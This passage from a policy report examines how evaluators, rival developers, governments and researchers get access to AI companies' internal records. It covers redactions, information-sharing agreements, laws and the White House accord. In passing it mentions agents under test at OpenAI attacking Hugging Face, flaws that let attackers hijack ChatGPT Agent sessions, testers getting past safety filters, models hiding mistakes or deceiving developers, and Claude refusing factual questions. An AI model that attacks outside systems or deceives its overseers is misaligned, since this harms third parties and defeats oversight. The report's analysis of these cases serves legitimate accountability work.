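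Algorithmic progress means improving the methods of building a model, so that developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. The table shows that METR saw estimates of this progress at Anthropic, but not whether they implied a twofold or a tenfold gain each year. The table is most useful to people who might be able to obtain the missing items, such as legislators, because they can use it to request specific items.

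METR could discuss the benchmark evidence, which included a finding that scores on Anthropic's combined index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After seeing all the evidence, including what was redacted, METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it. That range is about as wide, so the redacted evidence does not seem to have narrowed the estimate much, although it may have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real.

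The missing evidence probably matters more for explaining the acceleration than for measuring it. Readers can partly check how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but they mostly have to trust METR about the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Benchmark scores cannot show this, because they would rise in the same way if Anthropic had hired better researchers. The public evidence about the cause includes researchers' remarks and informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

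A company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it will redact. On 20 October METR published another review of Anthropic's August report, under older terms that let the company veto publication as well as redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing, but they had worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted the November assessment far more heavily, even though the terms were better for METR, most likely because METR had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

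### Anthropic's reasons and the case for publishing

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the material to evaluators and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It gave a narrower reason for the redactions in the November assessment, saying the details could help other AI developers go faster.

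That reason is partly about safety. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, telling competitors how to speed up makes things worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy serves each purpose. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR (2025) had gone further a year earlier, comparing the full and redacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and finding the redactions "justified on balance".

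Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, had argued for much more openness six weeks before the November assessment appeared. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could make the difficult judgments themselves.

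Cotra expects this to help in several ways. AI companies would learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they would likely weigh the risks differently because they gain less from fast progress. Everyone could also see which evaluators do careful work, so a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one.

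The hope that companies will learn from one another conflicts most directly with Anthropic's position. That hope makes sense for evidence about monitoring, because a rival that copies a good method makes its own models safer. But if a company shares evidence about how fast it is improving its models, a rival could use it to improve its own faster. In the case of the November assessment, Cotra's strongest argument is the one about judging evaluators, because someone who doubts METR's 80% figure cannot examine the evidence and decide whether METR weighed it well.

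Cotra accepts that companies will redact some things to protect intellectual property. The OpenAI report, which Cotra offers as a good example, left out the investigators' prompts and code, but Cotra still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of it is "about as good as mine". By contrast, METR wrote that readers of the Anthropic assessment have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

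Anthropic's case for redaction is strongest for the details of bottlenecks, because a competitor that knew what was holding Anthropic back and how the company planned to fix it could save months of work. The case is weaker for overall estimates of algorithmic progress. A competitor would learn from a single number how fast Anthropic was moving, but not how to keep up. The number might encourage the competitor to invest more, but METR's headline finding already does that.

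Concern about competitors also does not fully explain why Anthropic would not share the evidence in confidence. On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to the company about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), declining to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Anthropic might reasonably worry that politicians would leak the material, but it could address that by letting a second group of evaluators read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms as METR and say whether they agree.

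### How much METR holds back

METR has been unusually frank that its need for access affects what it publishes. In the pilot report, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and its "relatively high bar" for challenging redactions. A reader commented beneath the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful writer would leave out weak claims anyway, so the reluctance to challenge redactions is more worrying.

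In the OpenAI report, METR similarly admits that the investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI also suggested changes beyond its redactions, some of which led to edits in emphasis and tone. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports. In November it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

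There is good evidence that METR will criticise companies that give it access. In May 2026, it published a review (METR, 2026) of an earlier risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Without evidence from elsewhere, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access later that year.

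That example should reassure people who suspect METR of approving whatever companies tell it. But it cannot show how many criticisms METR softened or left out. The company had also chosen to invite scrutiny, and a less willing one might react differently.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial requirement. During its investigation at OpenAI, it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for the company's models, well under 1% of the $71 million it had recently raised. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because METR could not have analysed the transcripts in six days without the very high usage limits OpenAI gave it.

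Job offers are another possible source of influence, since AI companies and evaluators want to hire many of the same people. One member of the team assessing Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny. This was a sensible response, but such offers will probably become more common as embedded evaluators spend months working beside a company's staff.

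### METR's own security

A company that shares its secrets with METR also has to trust METR's security. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its public systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake.

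METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. It called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. METR had recently been handling confidential information about four competing developers for its pilot, which had an assessment period ending in March and a public report published in May. Companies might worry because a successful break-in could have exposed information about all four developers at once.

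Working inside a company reduces this danger. The investigators examined OpenAI's records at its offices, and the embedded team at Anthropic uses the company's hardware, so METR has to keep less confidential material on its own systems. But an evaluator who works on a company's computers depends on that company to keep them running, and may find it hard to investigate something without the company noticing.

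## What developers share with each other and with governments

AI developers also share some of their non-public records with competitors and governments. The public sees even less of this material than of METR's work, because the recipients rarely publish what they receive. Most of this sharing is voluntary, although the European Union and California now require some of it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

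The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by its member companies. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to warn one another about dangers specific to frontier AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Information about threats covers attempts to break into or manipulate a model and who might be responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon.

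Suppose a tester at Google finds a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to make a nerve agent. Google can pass the prompt to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, who can block it before it spreads. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes this sharing as voluntary, but Google has little reason to keep the prompt secret, and it benefits when other members share what they find. Information about capabilities is more awkward to share, because a company that warns its competitors about what its unreleased model can do also reveals how far ahead it is.

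The Forum's mandate mentions civil society and government as well as industry, but only the companies signed this agreement. A university researcher therefore gets nothing from it directly.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have used the agreement to share security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Outsiders cannot check how much each company contributed or held back. The most prominent reported use began in April 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started pooling information through the Forum about Chinese companies that were copying their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article for corporate AI buyers that relays a Bloomberg report. The Chinese companies used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Stopping the copying may improve safety somewhat, because a copy can lack the original's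 safeguards, but it also protects the three companies' revenue.

Developers can brief governments too. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes informal exchanges in which a company tells an agency about a new capability or early results from its own testing, on terms that both sides find useful. It wants clearer legal protection for companies that do this. The request is reasonable because competitors who exchange information can risk violating antitrust law, and a company that reports a problem to a regulator may be supplying evidence against itself. But a company that reports a problem should still face any penalties for causing it.

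### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and in August both published the results. Each company accessed the other's models through the API that paying developers use, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already on the market.

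Anthropic mostly tested OpenAI's models by observing their behavior in invented situations. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI tested whether Claude would follow the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resist jailbreaks, avoid making things up and refrain from scheming. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the Claude models generally handled conflicting instructions well. They also often refused to answer factual questions when their answers might have been wrong.

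Whether that last result is good depends on what the tester values, since a model that declines most hard questions makes few mistakes but also gives few useful answers. Each company had developed its models with its own tests in mind, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the two. The exercise was more useful for finding behaviour that a company's own staff had missed.

It also took place during a commercial dispute. Earlier that August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. Neither company appears to have published a second round.

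The access was modest. Each company let its closest competitor test its products with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers face, but neither had to hand over training data or an unreleased model. A developer that accepted this could presumably offer the same access to a vetted university group, which would not be trying to build a rival product.

### What government institutes see before release

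Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, regularly test models before public release. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute also relies on agreements with developers and has no legal right to see a model.

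In September 2025 both companies described what they had provided. OpenAI gave the British testers models trained to answer without the usual refusals, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and the reasoning text of the monitor that looks for biological misuse. Anthropic let the institutes attack prototypes of its safeguards and showed them how its filters had scored each attempt, which helped them find ways past the filters.

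The companies get free expert testing in return. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws, combined with another known technique, let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. However, the public usually learns about a flaw only after the company has fixed it and agreed to discuss it.

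President Trump set out a fuller American process in an executive order on 2 June 2026. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) notes that Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks earlier because of his own doubts. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the government can get a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or pre-release approval, so the government can ask to see a model but cannot use this order to block its release.

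An institute that has tested a model then has to decide which results to share. The developers have proposed a way to sort them, at least for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) summarises three tiers of information: public, shared with trusted networks of experts, and private. For example, a score and a description of the test might be public, while a transcript showing how a tester got past the safeguards might go only to experts.

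The tiers cover only biology and reflect the member companies' preliminary thinking. Many records will not fit into one tier. A transcript may contain one dangerous paragraph in 40 otherwise harmless pages, so someone has to decide case by case whether to release, redact or withhold it. If nobody else is appointed to decide, the developer will, and it may judge embarrassing records to be more hazardous than flattering ones.

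### Legal duties in Europe and California

Two sets of laws now compel some disclosure, and the White House accord adds a promise.

| | What the developer provides | Who receives it | What the developer can keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of training data | The public | Trade secrets; lists of individual works |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Sensitive details, from the public versions |
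| EU code of practice | Access to the model and related information | Qualified outside evaluators | Access before release, if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Incidents outside the legal definition |
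| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The public | Trade secrets and details that could endanger security |
| White House accord | Whatever an outside auditor needs to check the company's controls | The auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board | The accord does not specify |

In its template for training-data summaries, the European Commission asks developers to name large public data sets and the websites from which they collected the most material, but not to list individual documents. A researcher who suspects that a model was trained on test questions could learn that the developer had copied a certain website, but not whether the questions were on it when it was copied. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

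The code of practice is voluntary. Companies that sign it get a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others must show this some other way. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply with the Act.

The code goes further than any other rule here in requiring outside evaluation before release, but its exceptions could weaken that requirement considerably. The developer is the first to judge whether a new model is similar enough to an older one to skip outside testing, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the models are similar.

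California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can refuse public records requests for these reports, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymised yearly summary. Companies must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any.

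One of the most serious known incidents at an AI developer, the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, could arguably fall outside both California's law and the EU's AI Act because of how they define what they cover. Much of California's definition of a reportable incident requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Another part covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack meets those conditions. The European code covers serious cyberattacks that involve a model and asks for a first report within five days, but the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

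A court may obtain records that these laws miss. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action under a California computer fraud law over the attack. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask for internal documents, although a judge may seal sensitive ones.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

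Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will set up controls to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and assign an internal team to make sure the controls work. It will also have an independent auditor or evaluator check the controls, and independent board members will receive the reports.

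The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe. If a company decides to review one in every thousand of its agents' transcripts and does so, an auditor could approve the control even though it would miss most misbehaviour. The clause on auditors also doesn't specify which records they may see or require anyone to publish their findings.

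The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This order is slightly odd, because an auditor could be hired a month before there are any standards to audit against. Stan adds that the companies have no deadline for the audits.

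Enforcement is equally vague. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism for upholding it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force overseeing the accord told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". However, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line in the accord saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

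In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them. The question is still fair, because without any such rules a developer could choose an inexperienced or friendly firm and still keep its promise.

### Two reporting standards

STREAM, a standard that researchers published in 2025, sets out what a useful report should contain when a developer tests whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The report should explain what danger the test is meant to measure, how the questions were built and scored, and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. It should also give the uncertainty in the results, compare them with human performance where possible, and explain how they affected the developer's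 conclusion about risk.

STREAM sets out the details developers should report so that readers can interpret a model's test results. A score of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting could be alarming if experts score 40%, or reassuring if students score 80%. It could also mean little if the testers used a version of the model that refused a third of the questions.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions on access, independence and transparency for the relationship between a developer and an outside evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, introduced it in December 2025. A report could meet every STREAM criterion and still mislead if the developer had chosen the questions and could veto the findings. An independent evaluator with excellent access could also write a report too vague for anyone to check.

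Both standards are voluntary. They would matter more if a regulator or a contract referred to them, because developers could then no longer decide model by model how much to explain. The White House accord could easily have included such a reference for its auditors.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require some of these arrangements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The last two would slow companies down, for example by making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Embedded evaluators would help show whether companies had waited.

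Anthropic already has METR's team in place and was in early discussions in October with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Amodei writes that the White House accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". This somewhat overstates the accord, which calls for an outside assessor but not for one with an employee's access.

The difference matters because an embedded evaluator can see things that no one would think to put in a report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to staff. It also says there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

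Payment is the hardest of these to solve. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating. Whether Accenture meets Anthropic's own rule on financial independence depends on where its share of the money comes from and how much other business it does with Anthropic. A levy on all frontier developers, distributed by an independent body, would create fewer conflicts of interest than letting each company fund its own evaluator.

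David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping out smaller competitors. The criticism has some merit. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Anthropic is also helping to build the evaluation industry whose methods such a law might adopt.

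But the charge is weaker against embedded evaluators than against the plan's limits on speed. A delay between models could preserve the leading company's advantage, whereas an evaluator helps outsiders see that company's failings. METR has already used the access it received to criticise Anthropic's risk reports. A law could also exempt small developers, as California's does, and stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. If Anthropic opposed those changes, Sacks's case would be much stronger.

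Congress may not enact Amodei's proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that the prospects could improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, although the White House may still resist. Embedded evaluation is probably the easiest of Amodei's five elements to pass separately, because the companies that signed the accord have already accepted outside auditors in principle.

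## Where the pathogen and AI cases match and where they differ

Pathogen laboratories and AI developers differ most in how much power they have. Many pathogen rules protect poor laboratories and countries from rich users. In AI, the company that holds the data is usually far richer than the researchers requesting access.

| | Pathogen sequence data | AI evaluation and training data |
|---|---|---|
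| Contributors | Thousands of laboratories, many in poorer countries | A few rich companies, plus outside groups that write tests |
| What they gain | Credit; under WHO's schemes, a share of vaccines | Free testing and some public trust |
| Who can refuse | The laboratory or its government, until somebody else samples the pathogen | The developer, unless a law compels it |
| How soon users need the data | Within days in an outbreak | Within days after an incident; within months for most research |
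| Cost of a leak | A lost first paper or bargaining position; rarely, help to an attacker | A spoiled test, a lost trade secret, exposed users or help to an attacker |
| Who runs the system | Public databases, GISAID or WHO | Usually the developer |
| Penalty for a breach | Users may lose access, and laboratories their grants | Outsiders may lose access; developers mostly risk bad publicity |

### Rivals, deadlines and gatekeepers

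Laboratories that share pathogen sequences and developers that share AI data both worry about rivals. In virology, the rival is often another scientist who uses the data. Safety researchers rarely try to build competing models, so an AI developer worries instead that its data will reach another company through them. Letting the developer publish first would not prevent that. GISAID's ban on resharing comes closer to what the developer needs, and so does requiring researchers to work on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI.

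The laboratory's fear also ends once its paper is out. It then has little reason to restrict the sequence, so Pathoplexus can cap the wait at a year. A training method stays valuable until competitors discover it themselves, which could happen at any time, so a contract can't specify the date in advance.

Users in both fields sometimes need data within days. Vaccine designers could start work in January 2020 from one short file, but the investigators at OpenAI needed well over a thousand transcripts and had to return twice because of gaps. An AI company therefore has to supply staff who can explain the files, as well as meet a deadline for handing them over.

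The two fields are most alike in how much power the steward has. GISAID interpreted its own rules, decided who had broken them and cut off their access. A developer that runs its own access programme can do the same, but it is also the subject of the research. GISAID had no obvious stake in whether the coronavirus came from a market, while OpenAI has a large stake in what outsiders conclude about its models. The case for an independent steward is therefore stronger in AI than in virology.

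### When the contributor is the stronger side

The Nagoya Protocol's consent rule gives bargaining power to countries that have little, whereas AI developers already have plenty. METR's contracts were, in effect, prior consent on mutually agreed terms, and the companies used them to limit questions and redact findings. A legal right of consent would mostly give developers a more respectable reason to refuse access.

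GISAID's duty to collaborate with the contributor would do more damage if applied to AI data. Suppose a university team reads a developer's transcripts and finds that a model hides its mistakes. GISAID expected the scientists who analysed the Wuhan market data to seek the contributors' collaboration and wait for their paper. Under the same rule, the developer could hold back the team's finding until after the model's launch. A short comment period, like the week companies had in METR's pilot, would let the developer point out errors without allowing such a delay.

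In AI, the user needs protecting. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. No pathogen database has needed such standard terms or waiting periods, because a flu laboratory cannot hire the scientists who check its work.

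The universities and non-profits that write many of the tests AI developers run do resemble small virus laboratories. They have little money and depend on being credited for their work, and a much richer user can spoil their tests by training on them. GISAID's terms would suit them fairly well. A developer would identify itself, credit the test's makers and promise not to share the questions. The makers would add a ban on using the questions for training.

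### What a leak destroys

Downloading a pathogen sequence doesn't make it less useful, and wide sharing may make it more useful because more laboratories can compare it with their own. But a single leak can spoil an AI test question. The genome projects' practice of releasing everything overnight would therefore ruin many AI tests, though it would work for scores, settings and scoring rules, which stay informative after publication.

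Rules against misuse need the least adaptation. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain the same kind of information as the most sensitive virology papers. That information is equally dangerous whether it came from a poor laboratory or a rich company, so differences in power matter less for these rules.

Trade secrets and embarrassing facts are harder to tell apart. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the information an auditor might see into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and system designs), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (test results, logs and code). They find that technical access improves audits but raises the security risk. But an incident record with no code in it could harm a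 company's reputation more than a large technical log, so a developer that may withhold whatever it considers sensitive has a motive to exaggerate the danger of sharing such records.

### Records that nobody else can produce

A country has less control over access to a virus once a neighbouring country can sample it. A developer's control weakens similarly when it releases a model, because anyone with an account can prompt it, produce new transcripts and repeat many tests without the developer's help.

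They cannot do this for unreleased models, for the training process or for what agents did inside the company. If OpenAI had deleted the transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face, nobody could have recreated them, since it had also shut down the main model involved. A developer can therefore refuse indefinitely and lose nothing by waiting. This is a good reason to require developers by law to keep such records as well as disclose them.

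Selective sharing of AI data is hard to detect because a developer's logs usually have no second source, whereas two laboratories that sequence the same outbreak can expose each other's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

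Some of an AI developer's records could also incriminate it, for example by showing that it broke its own safety policy or misled its customers. South Africa had done nothing wrong when it was punished for reporting Omicron, so the obvious remedy there is for other countries to stop punishing honest reports. Promising never to act on evidence of a developer's wrongdoing would encourage developers to share their records but defeat much of the purpose of sharing them. Developers will probably withhold the most incriminating records if sharing is voluntary.

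### What a developer could get in return

The Nagoya Protocol expects users to share their profits. A safety researcher makes none from a developer's transcripts, so there is nothing to share.

Credit is a weak substitute because an acknowledgement in a research paper will win an AI company few customers. It may matter to the company's scientists, who also like to be cited. Free testing is worth more. For example, government testers found two flaws in one of OpenAI's products. But a company can get that benefit from confidential tests and still refuse to let anyone publish the results.

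Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards from third parties. Governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. Governments could also settle which AI risks ordinary insurance covers and require their AI suppliers to have explicit cover. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for good audits before setting a price. Brundage and colleagues also propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established good practice.

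Government purchasing looks the most practical of these. The plan to enforce vaccine sharing at the point of sale was weak because blocking a vaccine in a pandemic is hard, whereas a health ministry can much more easily turn down one supplier's chatbot. Government purchasing would have less effect on a developer that sells mainly to consumers, and a defence ministry that badly wanted a particular model might waive the audit. These rewards also have little in common with benefit-sharing, since the buyer is only refusing to buy a product that nobody independent has checked.

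### Do people in the training data have a claim?

With training data, the developer is a user as well as a contributor. AI companies now profit from material supplied by writers, artists and programmers, many of whom were not asked. Indonesia made much the same complaint about its flu viruses. Thomas's argument in *Large Looting Models* about genetic sequences extends naturally to people whose books were used for training.

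Their claim is similarly fair, but its legal and practical basis is weaker. Under the Nagoya Protocol, one government can negotiate for everything collected on its territory. No equivalent body can give consent for every novelist, and countries disagree about whether training on a copyrighted book requires permission. One novel's contribution to a model trained on millions of documents is also hard to determine. Governments faced that problem with sequences and chose a common fund. A levy on AI companies could work the same way, but the nearly empty Cali Fund suggests it would have to be compulsory.

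None of this would justify giving writers a veto over safety researchers' access. The writers' claim is against the company, for payment or for a say in how it uses their work. They would often gain from letting an outsider inspect the training data, since that could reveal whether their books are in it. People whose private conversations with a chatbot became training data are more like the patient who gave the swab. A researcher's access could harm their privacy even if the company had paid them.

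### Vetted researchers under Article 40

EU law already takes some decisions about access away from the company that holds the data. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies to services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. They must give approved researchers non-public data for studying "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children.

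The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers apply to a national regulator and describe the data they need. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the project and can keep the data secure, and they must promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is based normally has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline and sets the terms of access, which might include using a trusted research environment that logs every access.

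The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. Commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions, but they are not an automatic ground for refusal. If the regulator rejects the platform's objection, the platform can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator does not have to take part.

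METR's contracts left most of these decisions to the companies. Researchers are also treated better under Article 40 than GISAID's users are, because a regulator must give reasons when it refuses them access. The regulator can still withdraw access later, and in Ireland it may do so if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site.

The results so far are poor. Applications opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). That month, a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). There were still no approvals in September, according to a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller (summarised in Bruns,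 *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), however, write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. In the week the rules took effect, AlgorithmWatch announced only that it had requested access, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the request for an approval.

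In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their failed application for TikTok data, which they wanted in order to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the first day, and two of the team's three members had taken part in a pilot exercise on the procedure. In February the Irish regulator ruled that they had failed five of the seven criteria. It found that they had not proved they were researchers, although they worked full-time at universities, because their documents were not in one of its official languages. They now advise treating an application as a legal case and having the university's lawyers and data security staff help prepare it from the start.

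Their mistakes explain one rejection, but the system also has a bottleneck. One regulator, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

Even a decision made on time would be slow for AI. Eighty working days is about 112 calendar days, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days. Someone who applied the day a model launched could still be waiting for a decision when the next one came out.

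Article 40 will soon apply to an AI developer. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function as a related system, and point out that training data affect the quality of what users read. If regulators agree, researchers might be able to request some of OpenAI's test results, since the regulation's examples of available data include pre-launch tests of new features. Tests of a model that OpenAI uses only internally would probably remain unavailable, because the law covers risks from the public service.

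OpenAI could also dispute what counts as data. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) finds that Article 40 never defines "data" and that platforms take it to mean aggregated, anonymised, ready-made data sets. Under that interpretation, OpenAI could supply a table of how often ChatGPT refuses harmful requests without supplying any of the conversations used to compile it.

The penalties are at least serious, with a maximum fine of 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including terms of service that barred researchers from collecting public posts (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X then had 90 working days to correct this, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital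 Services Act*. That part of the case concerned public data, and the Commission has yet to show what it would do to a company that withheld internal records from a vetted researcher.

### What bank examiners can demand

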